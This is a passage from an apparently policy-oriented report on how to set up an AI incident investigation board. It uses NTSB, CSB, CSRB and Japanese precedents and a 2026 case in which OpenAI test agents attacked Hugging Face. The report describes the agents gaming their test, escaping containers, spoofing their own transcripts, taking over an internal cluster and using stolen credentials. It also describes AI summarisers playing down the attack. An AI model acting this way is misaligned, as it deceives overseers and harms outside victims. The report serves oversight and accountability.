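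GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which Hugging Face could not do when it disclosed the attack. Nobody can tell a company to keep the transcripts without knowing which company has them.

### What to keep, and from when

Aviation offers a useful model for a duty to preserve evidence. Under the NTSB's regulations, an airline must preserve the wreckage and all records of the flight until the board takes over or releases them. It may move wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and it must first make sketches, notes and photographs if possible. An equivalent rule for AI would let a security team shut down and wipe a compromised machine, as OpenAI did, but would require the team to copy its disks first unless the delay would endanger others.

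The transcripts are the most important evidence because nobody can replay an agent's run exactly, since the same model given the same instructions may act differently the next time. Investigators also need the weights of the exact version involved, along with its instructions, tools and scoring program. With these they could run the test a hundred times and measure how often the agents look for a way to cheat, which helps show whether July's events were a fluke.

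Transcripts are less reliable when agents can fake their own logs. Under the federal guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, which in practice means storing a copy where the agents can't reach it. Investigators can also compare the developer's records with the victim's, since an agent inside OpenAI's network could not easily alter the logs on every server it attacked. To detect changes by the company itself, the board could require a cryptographic fingerprint of each file on the first day. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it won't match if anyone later alters the file.

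Records of human decisions matter as much as records of the model. Investigators would want the June 27 alert, the advice that the test could continue, and whatever the staff wrote to one another that day. But a rule that preserves such records may lead companies to write less down. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) summarizes a paper arguing that companies already write less about the causes of an incident because plaintiffs can use the analysis against them. Since a duty to keep documents can't preserve an analysis that nobody wrote, it works best for records that computers produce automatically, which a law could require companies to generate.

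The duty to preserve evidence should begin at the first sign of a possible incident, well before any deadline for reporting it. At OpenAI, that first sign would have been the unauthorized internet access that staff noticed in late May. If the duty had begun only when OpenAI recognized the attack in July, almost two months of evidence might have been lost.

Storing the evidence costs little compared with training a frontier model. Handling the other people's secrets it contains is harder. A full set of transcripts from July would probably include credentials and private data that the agents copied from Hugging Face, and the company might reasonably want them deleted. The law would have to specify who may open such files and how to protect them for as long as investigators need them.

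### Report facts, then choose cases

Before the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had a reporting rule, it learned of accidents from the news and from calls to a federal hotline for chemical spills. In February 2019, a federal judge ordered it to issue a rule within twelve months. Companies now have eight hours to notify the board of a chemical release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. A plant manager can apply this test without a lawyer, because it is usually obvious whether someone has been hospitalized.

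A reporting rule for AI should also depend on facts that the developer can observe, such as whether an agent has left its test environment. LawAI's list includes a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and unauthorized copying of unreleased weights, all reportable whether or not harm results. California's governor asked for a wider definition in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and in November state officials recommended more reporting, but SB 53 has not yet changed.

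The rule also shouldn't depend on the model's size. LawAI notes that public data doesn't show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded SB 53's computing threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a University of Toronto experiment showing that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer to report it, so victims and researchers also need a way to alert the board.

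The board should decide separately which incidents to investigate, using judgments that a reporting rule ought to avoid. It could be required to investigate any death, serious injury or major damage to outsiders. Without such harm, it would investigate if the incident could easily have been serious and was also either new or apparently concealed.

The board could judge potential harm by changing one circumstance and asking what would have happened. For example, if the agents had attacked a hospital network instead of Hugging Face, patients might have died. An incident is new if nobody yet understands its cause, or if it happened despite a fix that should have prevented it. Either the model, as with the faked logs, or the company may conceal an incident. Treating concealment as a reason to investigate leaves companies with less to gain from hiding incidents, though a company's silence alone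 doesn't prove concealment, since the law may not have required disclosure.

The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify for an investigation. The visa applications probably would not, because they did no harm and could have done little, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. The RubyGems incident is less clear. Stolen credentials could have let attackers tamper with software that many other programs use, so the board would at least want to see the transcripts before deciding.

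### Would the board drown in reports?

An obvious objection is that a small board could not handle the number of cases. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A board with the CSB's budget could investigate only a few of them in depth. Near misses would add many more reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a near miss, developers might file thousands of reports, and the board would struggle to find the few that mattered.

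When an agent tries to cheat but stays inside its test environment, the attempt usually shows only that the environment works. Developers could reduce this volume by counting such attempts and reporting the totals every few months, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for less urgent events. They would then file individual reports only for agents that escaped or came within one safeguard of escaping.

The board can also investigate small incidents together. In 2006, the CSB published a study of 281 fires and explosions caused by combustible dust over 25 years, many of which would never have justified an investigation of their own. An AI board could do the same for incidents in which a model mistakes a live website for a practice one, including the visa applications.

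Lawmakers should not require the board to investigate every serious incident, as the CSB must for accidents, because that duty is impossible to meet. But a board that can choose its cases could avoid those that would embarrass a powerful company, and outsiders would struggle to notice because they never see the reports. The board should therefore have to publish a short explanation whenever it declines to investigate an incident in which an agent got into someone else's systems. Even a staff of forty could write a page or two on each of several dozen incidents a year.

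## Powers to compel evidence from an AI company

A company that keeps its evidence still doesn't have to show it to anyone. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had the transcripts, the prototype's weights and the staff who had seen the alerts, and it chose which outsiders could examine this evidence and for how long. An accident board could demand the same evidence by law. American investigators have had such powers for decades, but a company with good lawyers can delay their investigations for years.

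### What the two boards can demand

The chairman of the NTSB, or someone the chairman designates, can issue a subpoena by signing it, without a judge's permission or any suspicion that someone broke the law. The U.S. Code lets the board require witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. The CSB's statute gives a similar power to the board as a whole, which can delegate it to a member or an employee. The NTSB's arrangement would suit a small AI board better, because two members who disagreed might otherwise be unable to issue a subpoena.

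Both boards can subpoena anyone who holds relevant evidence, including suppliers and customers. An AI board would need the same power. In July 2026, the agents launched part of their attack from a program that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, so OpenAI never held all the evidence.

The boards can also inspect sites and records. U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* lets an NTSB investigator who shows credentials and a written notice enter the property where an accident happened, do anything necessary for the investigation, and inspect records. The CSB has a similar right and can take samples. An investigator would learn little from walking through an AI company's data center. The useful equivalent is an account on the company's systems that lets investigators search the logs themselves.

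Congress has had to update the NTSB's law as the evidence changed. In 2018 it added electronic records to what the board may inspect. In 2024 it let the board demand whatever it needs to read a recording, as well as the design data it needs to run its own simulations of an accident. Investigators can therefore check a manufacturer's account of a crash without relying on the manufacturer's simulator. For AI, the closest equivalent to these simulations would be running the model again under the same conditions.

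Only the NTSB can decide how to test the evidence, who does the testing and who may watch. An engine maker can't insist on examining its own engine first. The NTSB's investigations also have priority over those of other federal agencies, although the board must yield that priority to the FBI if the attorney general finds that an intentional crime may have caused the accident. The CSB has no such priority, and by law it must coordinate with other agencies.

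Priority over other agencies would matter less for AI evidence than for an aircraft engine, because several agencies can hold copies of the same transcript. It would matter more for witnesses, who may become guarded after their first interview with a prosecutor. But a priority clause like the NTSB's covers only federal agencies, so it would not stop Alabama's attorney general from investigating first.

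An AI company will object that its transcripts and training records contain trade secrets. Under both laws, trade-secret status limits what either board may reveal, but the company must still hand the material over. The NTSB may share a trade secret with another federal agency, a congressional committee or a court that will keep it confidential. It may also publish one to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. A company that wants the CSB to keep a document confidential must show that publishing it would probably substantially harm its competitive position.

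The NTSB's rules for cockpit recordings could also work for an agent's written reasoning. The board cannot release the recording, but it must publish a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. An AI board could publish the passages that explain an attack and withhold the rest, which might reveal how the company trains its models.

The weakness of all these powers is that investigators need a court to enforce them. If a company ignores a subpoena, the NTSB has to ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish the company for contempt only if it then disobeys the order. The CSB can use some of EPA's powers to gather information, but it has also ended up in court.

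### Transocean's three years

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in April 2010, the CSB asked Transocean, the company that owned the rig, to preserve its evidence. It then served five subpoenas for written answers and documents, including those from Transocean's internal investigation. BP and others cooperated. Transocean handed over some of the material but argued that the board had no authority to investigate the accident. The CSB spent almost a year trying to persuade the company otherwise, and in October 2011 the government asked a federal court to enforce the subpoenas.

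Courts usually enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate, the information is reasonably relevant and the demand isn't unreasonably broad or burdensome. The appeals court's main opinion in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (Reavley, 2014) describes the government's initial burden as "minimal". Transocean mainly disputed the agency's authority, making two arguments.

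The CSB may investigate a release only if it comes from a "stationary source", and one of Transocean's arguments was that its rig was not one. The company said that a floating rig with its own engines was a vessel, and that the rig was constantly moving because its thrusters had to keep correcting its position. Reavley replied that the thrusters were there to hold the rig still. The rig had been over the well for about two months, connected to the seabed by 5,000 feet of drill pipe. And the law's own definition of a stationary source covered "installations" and did not exclude vessels.

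Transocean's other argument was that the CSB may not investigate any marine oil spill. The law bars it from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate", and Transocean's reading depended partly on the comma. The trial court thought the ban covered only spills that the NTSB could investigate, and found that this spill was not one of them. Both courts also held that the CSB was investigating the gas release and explosion, which came before the spill.

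One of the three appeals judges accepted these objections, writing in a dissent in *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* that the CSB was entering an area Congress had barred it from investigating. The board had never tried to investigate an accident involving an offshore oil spill.

But it is difficult to see why Transocean fought so hard. It said that it had no privacy interest in the documents, many of which were already public. An earlier ruling in the same case, the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (2013), called it "remarkable" that the company had nevertheless resisted for about 31 months, 21 of them in litigation. Transocean had lost in the trial court that spring and asked to withhold the documents until its appeal was over. The appeals court refused, partly because a judge could order the CSB to return them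 if Transocean won.

Transocean handed over 280,000 documents in August 2013, more than three years after the blowout (Moure-Eraso, 2015, *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*). The appeals court upheld the CSB's authority in September 2014, and the dispute continued until March 2015, when the full court declined to rehear the case. On the same timetable, a board investigating the Hugging Face attack would receive OpenAI's documents in late 2029.

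Transocean caused only part of the delay. The CSB published the first two volumes of its report in June 2014 (Moure-Eraso, 2014, *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*), but the last two did not appear until 2016. The agency's internal conflict was at its worst during those years.

A company can also accept a board's authority to investigate but dispute the scope of the investigation. After an explosion at a refinery in 2015, the CSB demanded information about the risk of future chemical releases there. The company argued that the board could ask only about the release that had happened, and a trial judge refused to enforce some of the subpoenas. EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB’s Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases* reports that an appeals court sided with the board. OpenAI could similarly argue that the message boards its agents used in May and June are out of scope because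 they were not part of the July attack.

A law for AI would give companies many other grounds to challenge the board's authority. If it covered only models above California's computing threshold, OpenAI could have contested whether the prototype qualified. If it covered only "deployed" models, OpenAI could have said it never meant to release the prototype. Lawmakers could avoid both disputes by basing the board's authority, like the duty to report, on what happened.

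They could also require companies to hand over evidence while they appeal, as Transocean eventually had to, and give the first court a few weeks to rule. A company that won could get its files back, but investigators would still know what was in them. That would harm the company, but waiting three years would probably make the investigation useless for preventing the next incident.

### Six days at OpenAI

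Investigation by consent was much faster. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on July 20, 2026. Nine days later it agreed to let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and they started work at its offices that evening. They spent two days there, then returned for two more visits in August at OpenAI's invitation. Their report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. It was 91 pages long, more than twice the length of OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

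The agreement limited them to seven questions. They could examine which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, and whether they concealed their actions. At OpenAI's request, they also considered whether the test itself had contributed. They could not investigate how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

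OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from July 7 or later. The period excluded both the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the following week, when agents took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. For the first two visits, it gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the attack. They noted in a draft that this selection was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In all, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries. They also talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

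The outside researchers could not run the prototype, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had encrypted the model and shut it down. The outside researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask its staff to find the data they needed.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the agreement's general scope and terms. It withheld details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

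### What the researchers found

The agents had attacked Hugging Face to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using. They had read the published paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts to see whether they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had. An investigator who subpoenaed the scoring program would have learned in an afternoon that the check didn't exist, but would have needed the transcripts to learn that the agents believed it did.

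Because the agents expected someone to check their transcripts, many tried to falsify them. Some broke out of the container that was supposed to confine them and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. The transcript would then record one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript recorded a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output it showed was "SPOOFTEST".

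Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they evaluated. All the cases were small, obvious tests. The agents also had to set up the trick in steps that the transcript recorded, which would help an investigator who knew what to look for. The researchers found no sign that agents had falsified their records on a larger scale, but could not rule it out. Their search had missed at least one case they knew about from elsewhere.

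The three researchers had to rely on AI for much of the reading, because a single transcript could run to millions of words and they had only six days. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis for them. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers caught these mistakes but expected that they had missed others.

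GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because about 5 percent of the attacking agents were copies of it, and it often took the attackers' side. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The copy that summarized this did not make clear that the submission was malicious. When the researchers asked a second copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

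Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They checked many passages by hand and could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, so their main findings don't depend only on what the model told them. The model's summaries of why individual agents acted as they did deserve less trust.

### Was the investigation independent?

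OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls METR's work an independent investigation, and there is some basis for this. METR took no payment, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and they disagreed with the company's original explanation of the motive. When they complained about the first batch of transcripts, OpenAI supplied a thousand more, which a company seeking a whitewash would be unlikely to do.

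In September, Casar objected to the terms, telling OpenAI that he was deeply concerned about the limited scope and describing the researchers as "hand-picked" and their access as supervised. He also said that letting three people read the logs was no substitute for releasing them. OpenAI's own report supplied little of what was missing. According to a critical review, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, it contained almost none of the agents' reasoning in their own words and none of its employees' reasoning at all.

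The agreement gave METR the transcripts and staff interviews, but METR had asked for more. In a proposal published the day before the agreement, it said that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. It also recommended experiments in which a company retrains a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

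In a footnote to their report, the researchers acknowledge that they knew a company that disliked the result might not invite outsiders next time, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators are more independent in this respect because they don't need an airline's invitation to investigate.

The researchers seem to have been free to draw their own conclusions but not to choose what they investigated. OpenAI reported that attempts to probe its systems for ways to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had rewarded this behavior. It also suspected that the agents' habit of contacting one another came from training that taught them to work in teams. These may be the most useful findings in either report for anyone building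 the next model, but no outsider had permission to check them.

### Questions that consent left open

In August, Casar and 28 other members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter with 23 numbered questions, several with many parts. Among other things, they asked for the exact instructions and scoring incentives the agents had received. In September, Casar complained that both August reports described the instructions and incentives without releasing them. The table combines questions from his letters with topics that the METR and Redwood researchers could not cover.

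| Open question | Evidence that would help settle it | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did OpenAI tell the agents, and how did it score them? | The task prompts and the scoring program | Subpoena for documents, with protection for trade secrets |
| How did the behavior arise in training? | Training records and transcripts, and experiments that leave out part of the training data | Subpoena for the records, and authority to order tests |
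| Would the agents do it again, or do something worse? | The model's weights, with the original instructions, tools and scoring program, for repeated runs | Authority to run the model and decide how to test it |
| What did agents do before June 26 and after July 13? | Full transcripts and server logs from May through July | Subpoena without dates set by the company, and direct access to the logs |
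| Had anyone, or any model, disconnected monitoring during earlier tests? | Records of changes to the monitoring systems, and testimony from those who ran them | Inspection of the systems, and subpoena for witnesses |
| How had OpenAI rated the models' danger before testing them? | Risk assessments with dates and the names of those who approved them | Subpoena for documents |
| Why did staff let testing continue after the June 27 alert? | The alert, messages between staff, and testimony | Subpoena for documents and witnesses |
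| What happened to the credentials and data the agents took? | Records from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the services the agents passed through | Subpoenas to other companies |

Investigators could answer several of these questions by subpoenaing documents, and OpenAI could answer some of them voluntarily now. The question about repeating the behavior is harder. OpenAI has kept the prototype's weights, so investigators could in principle repeat the test and change one condition at a time. An ordinary subpoena might get them a copy of the weights, but they would also need authority like the NTSB's to control the test, because a company that ran it for them could choose the conditions that made its model look best.

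Testimony would be just as valuable. The nine people who spoke to the outside researchers helped explain the agents' behavior and the data. The agreement did not cover the decision to let the tests continue, so a board would need to hear from the people who made that decision.

### What a subpoena cannot supply

Even a board that won every legal argument and received all the evidence in the table would need people who could understand that evidence. The first message on the agents' main message board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for help because nothing in the program it had to attack used the output of the flaw it had to exploit. Tens of thousands of messages followed, many of them more obscure.

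By law, the NTSB can hire consultants, borrow staff from other agencies and accept unpaid help. An AI board would need the same powers, because few people can investigate AI incidents and many of them already work at the companies that would be under investigation.

The board would also need a lot of computing power. The METR and Redwood researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, which is almost 3 percent of the CSB's annual budget. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute tenfold. Without the increase, they could not have got through so many transcripts in time. Running the prototype again would add to the cost, since it was comparable in size to a leading commercial model and July's tests had involved tens of thousands of agents.

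A law could require the company to provide the computing for free, but the company might then be able to see what the investigators were looking for. Another company's model could read the transcripts, though OpenAI would object strongly to sending them to a competitor. Running a freely available model on the board's own machines would avoid both problems, but the model would probably be less capable than the best commercial ones, and the board would have to pay for the machines.

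Legal powers are also weaker abroad. The NTSB can summon witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States, and a US court can usually make an American company produce files that it controls but stores abroad. Neither power is much use against a foreign developer with no American office. In aviation, an international agreement lets the countries where an aircraft was designed, built and registered take part when another country investigates a crash. AI has no equivalent agreement, so a board investigating an attack by a foreign company's AI agents might get evidence only from the victim.

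Finally, a court can't make unreliable records accurate. OpenAI copied the contents of the message board on July 20, but agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran it by July 19 and could have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the agents they studied had little reason to delete messages and had failed when they tried. Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, partly because the agents' containers had restarted and wiped their recent history. OpenAI could fully comply with a subpoena and still hand over records with the same gaps.

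## Keeping the investigators independent

A board can have every legal power it needs and still go easy on a rich company, or on the government that appointed its members. Six protections make this less likely, covering who appoints the investigators, who can fire them, who controls their budget, how separate they are from the regulator, what ties they may have to the industry, and whether they know enough to check what a company tells them. All six have failed somewhere, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court greatly weakened the protection against firing.

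### Appointment and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which examined major hacks, was the closest thing the United States has had to an accident board for software. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. It had about fifteen part-time members. Some were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI, and others worked for technology and security companies. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google. The board had no subpoena power, so companies answered its questions only if they chose to.

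The board's April 2024 report on Microsoft was harsh, even though a board like this sounds easy to capture. The year before, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce departments. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had failed to promptly correct a probable explanation, published in September 2023, of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft later realized that it had no evidence for this explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

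Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, did not take part in that review. The other industry members seem to have helped, since they knew what good key management looked like and could tell when an answer was evasive. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with less to lose could have ignored the board. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because the victims included a Cabinet member and the federal government is one of its biggest customers.

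The CSRB's main weakness was that it had no law of its own. On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. The memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals removed the CSRB's non-government members while it was investigating a Chinese hack of American telephone networks, as Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported. The hackers had breached at least nine companies.

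The dismissals required neither proof of wrongdoing nor approval from Congress. By contrast, the CSB is still open even though Trump has asked Congress in six budgets to stop funding it. The CSRB also lost its experience when the members were dismissed. One of them told Axios that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board in 2024, expected any new members to start almost from scratch, with little more than interview notes.

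### The end of protection against firing

The laws that created the NTSB and the CSB allow the president to remove a board member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a rule lawyers call for-cause protection. Voting for a report that embarrasses the White House is none of these, so a member fired for such a vote could sue to get the job back.

These clauses rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the FTC's for-cause clause was unconstitutional, and overruled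 what remained of the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Anyone who exercises part of that power does so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to fire them. The FTC clearly exercises it, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues them in federal court. Roberts also made the practical argument that if the president controls the whole executive branch, voters know whom to blame when it does badly. He thought agencies free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress.

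This argument is serious for a regulator but weaker for an accident investigator. Voters can blame a president for a regulator's mistake only if they know about it, and an investigator whom the president can fire has a reason not to tell them.

The majority left a small opening for bodies that only investigate. It cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which might merely help Congress to legislate. The NTSB writes no safety rules for airlines and fines nobody. That seemed to give a chance to Alvin Brown, who was the NTSB's vice chair until May 5, 2025, when a White House official dismissed him in a short email that gave no reason. His lawyers argued in Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) that the board does not wield substantial executive power.

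Brown lost his case on October 31, 2026, when Dabney Friedrich, a federal trial judge, held that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress cannot shield them from the president, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Friedrich also dismissed Brown's discrimination claim and a related suit in which he tried to remove the man who now holds his seat. An appeals court could still disagree, but Brown's term ends on December 31, 2026, so he would probably never serve again. Even a valid for-cause clause protects a member too slowly when a lawsuit takes as long as the rest of the term.

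Other courts are still working out how far the Supreme Court's ruling goes. In September, an appeals court upheld the firing of three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and a judge closed their case on November 30 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026)). That commission regulates products, so the result is weak evidence of how courts would treat investigators. In mid-November, another appeals court was weighing the removal of members of two obscure boards (Birle's *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026)).

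The CSB has the same removal clause as the NTSB and a slightly better argument for keeping it. The NTSB hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the aviation regulator has suspended, which looks like the FTC's power to decide cases, and the CSB has no similar role. But the CSB issues subpoenas and has written a binding rule that makes companies report accidents, so a president who fired one of its members would probably still win in court.

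The March 2026 firing of Todd Inman, an NTSB member, illustrates what the clause used to offer. Inman had been a public face of the investigation into a collision near Washington between an airliner and an Army helicopter. He told the Associated Press (2026) that he was given no reason for his dismissal. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House then accused him of misconduct involving alcohol, and that he called the firing a "political hit job". Either side may be right. Under a valid for-cause clause, a judge could have made the White House prove the misconduct, but after the Slaughter decision the White House no longer needs a reason.

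### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several other tools Congress has. The Senate can refuse to confirm a president's nominees. Congress can set a quorum, the minimum number of board members who must take part in a decision. It can also require a supermajority for important votes, so that on a board balanced between the parties, the president's side needs at least one vote from the other party.

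Although these tools make it harder for a president to use a board, they also make it easier to stop one. The NTSB needs three members for a quorum, under the U.S. Code's *General organization*. After Inman's firing, its website listed three. The president could then have stopped the board from adopting reports by dismissing one more member, without persuading anyone to change a finding.

An AI board therefore needs a way to publish when its members can't vote. The NTSB's staff already releases preliminary reports and much of the evidence before the members decide on a cause. A law for AI could require the staff to publish the facts by a fixed date, no matter how many members remained. A president might still pressure the staff, but outsiders could ask a court to enforce the deadline. The nonprofit PEER similarly sued the CSB for failing to write its reporting rule.

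Congress could also put the board in the legislative branch. The majority in the Slaughter case wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, is one example. The president cannot fire its head, who serves a single fifteen-year term. An AI board on this model would be well placed to investigate an incident involving a federal agency's own AI agents.

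But such a board would probably have weaker powers over companies. The Slaughter majority placed the power to go to court at "the very core of executive authority", so a board outside the executive branch might not be able to enforce its own subpoenas. It would have to ask a congressional committee to issue them, much as NAIIC could ask Japan's Diet. A committee can take weeks to agree, and the company under investigation may have allies on it. For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the evidence was mostly in private hands, enforceable subpoenas seem more important than protection from the president.

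State governments have more freedom, because the Slaughter decision concerns the powers of the US president, not those of governors. California could protect members of its own board from being removed without cause, subject to the state constitution. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters there, so much of the evidence would be within a state board's reach.

### Budgets and the regulator

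Unlike the CSB, some agencies have funding that needs no annual vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the bureau's director has to request the money. In February 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting director and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter.

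Permanent funding is poor protection if the president can replace the person who asks for it. A law could make the payment automatic. It could also require AI developers to pay a levy, just as the US nuclear regulator charges the companies it licenses. No single developer could then punish the board by withholding its share, but the industry would have a lasting reason to complain that the board cost too much.

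Advocates of separating investigators from the regulator usually cite aviation, but the CSRB is a more recent example. Biden ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, a campaign in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a software update. The Department of Homeland Security instead had the board study a flaw in Log4j, a widely used program. In 2024 the news organization ProPublica reported that the board had never reviewed SolarWinds, and that a thorough review might have exposed a weakness in Microsoft's software years earlier. Officials replied that others had already studied the attack.

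That may be true, but the department was in a poor position to decide. Hackers had broken into its own systems during the SolarWinds campaign, and its cybersecurity agency was supposed to help protect the rest of the government. A full review would have had to cover why those defenses failed, but the department chose the board's cases, so it never had to explain the failure.

### Japan's second attempt

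After the Fukushima accident, Japan tried to fix several of these problems at once by replacing both of its nuclear safety bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The NRA is mainly a regulator rather than an accident investigator, but its record is a good test of the remedies for capture.

The NRA is formally part of the Environment Ministry, so it is separate from METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It also belongs to a legal category of commissions that make decisions without orders from a minister. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. To break the habit of loyalty to METI, a "no return" rule in the law bars the NRA's staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear energy.

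The protections against conflicts of interest were weaker. The government that set up the NRA wrote guidelines, which were policy rather than law, against appointing commissioners with recent ties to the nuclear industry. In 2014 a new government chose the nuclear engineer Satoru Tanaka, who had recently received money from a foundation linked to TEPCO, and declined to apply the guidelines.

The "no return" rule also had a gap, because it restricts where officials may go but not where they come from. By the summer of 2022, former METI officials held the three most senior posts on the NRA's staff. That December, an anti-nuclear group, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, revealed that NRA staff had been meeting privately with METI about a plan to let reactors run longer. The staff acknowledged seven meetings, held before the commissioners had taken up the question in public.

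Japan had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20. The government wanted to stop counting the years when a reactor was shut down for safety reviews, so that some could run past 60. In February 2023, the commissioners voted four to one for new inspection rules to fit this plan. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against, saying that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not make reactors safer. Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted in favor but complained that the commission had been rushed to meet a deadline set by others.

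The NRA had a reasonable defense. It had said in 2020 that how long a reactor could run was a policy question for the government, and that the NRA's job was to check whether an old reactor was still safe. The new rules require such a check after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. Still, Sugiyama's complaint suggests that the government's timetable mattered more than it should have. The public disagreement is some evidence of independence, since nobody at the old agency, NISA, is known to have voted openly against a plan that METI wanted.

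Stronger evidence came in November 2024, when the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. It was the first refusal under the rules written after the accident. Japan's big power companies owned the operator, which had earlier altered geological records it submitted for the review. The NRA noticed the changes and suspended the review while it investigated.

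By then the NRA had approved 17 reactors and refused one. Operators had closed about twenty others, some because meeting the new rules would have cost too much, and a regulator that deters weak applications will have few to reject. On the whole, the remedies worked best where the law was explicit. The commissioners' legal status let them refuse a powerful applicant, while METI's influence came through hiring and private meetings, which the law did not cover. An AI board could require its staff to record every contact with a company or ministry and publish the list.

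### Investigating with the manufacturer's help

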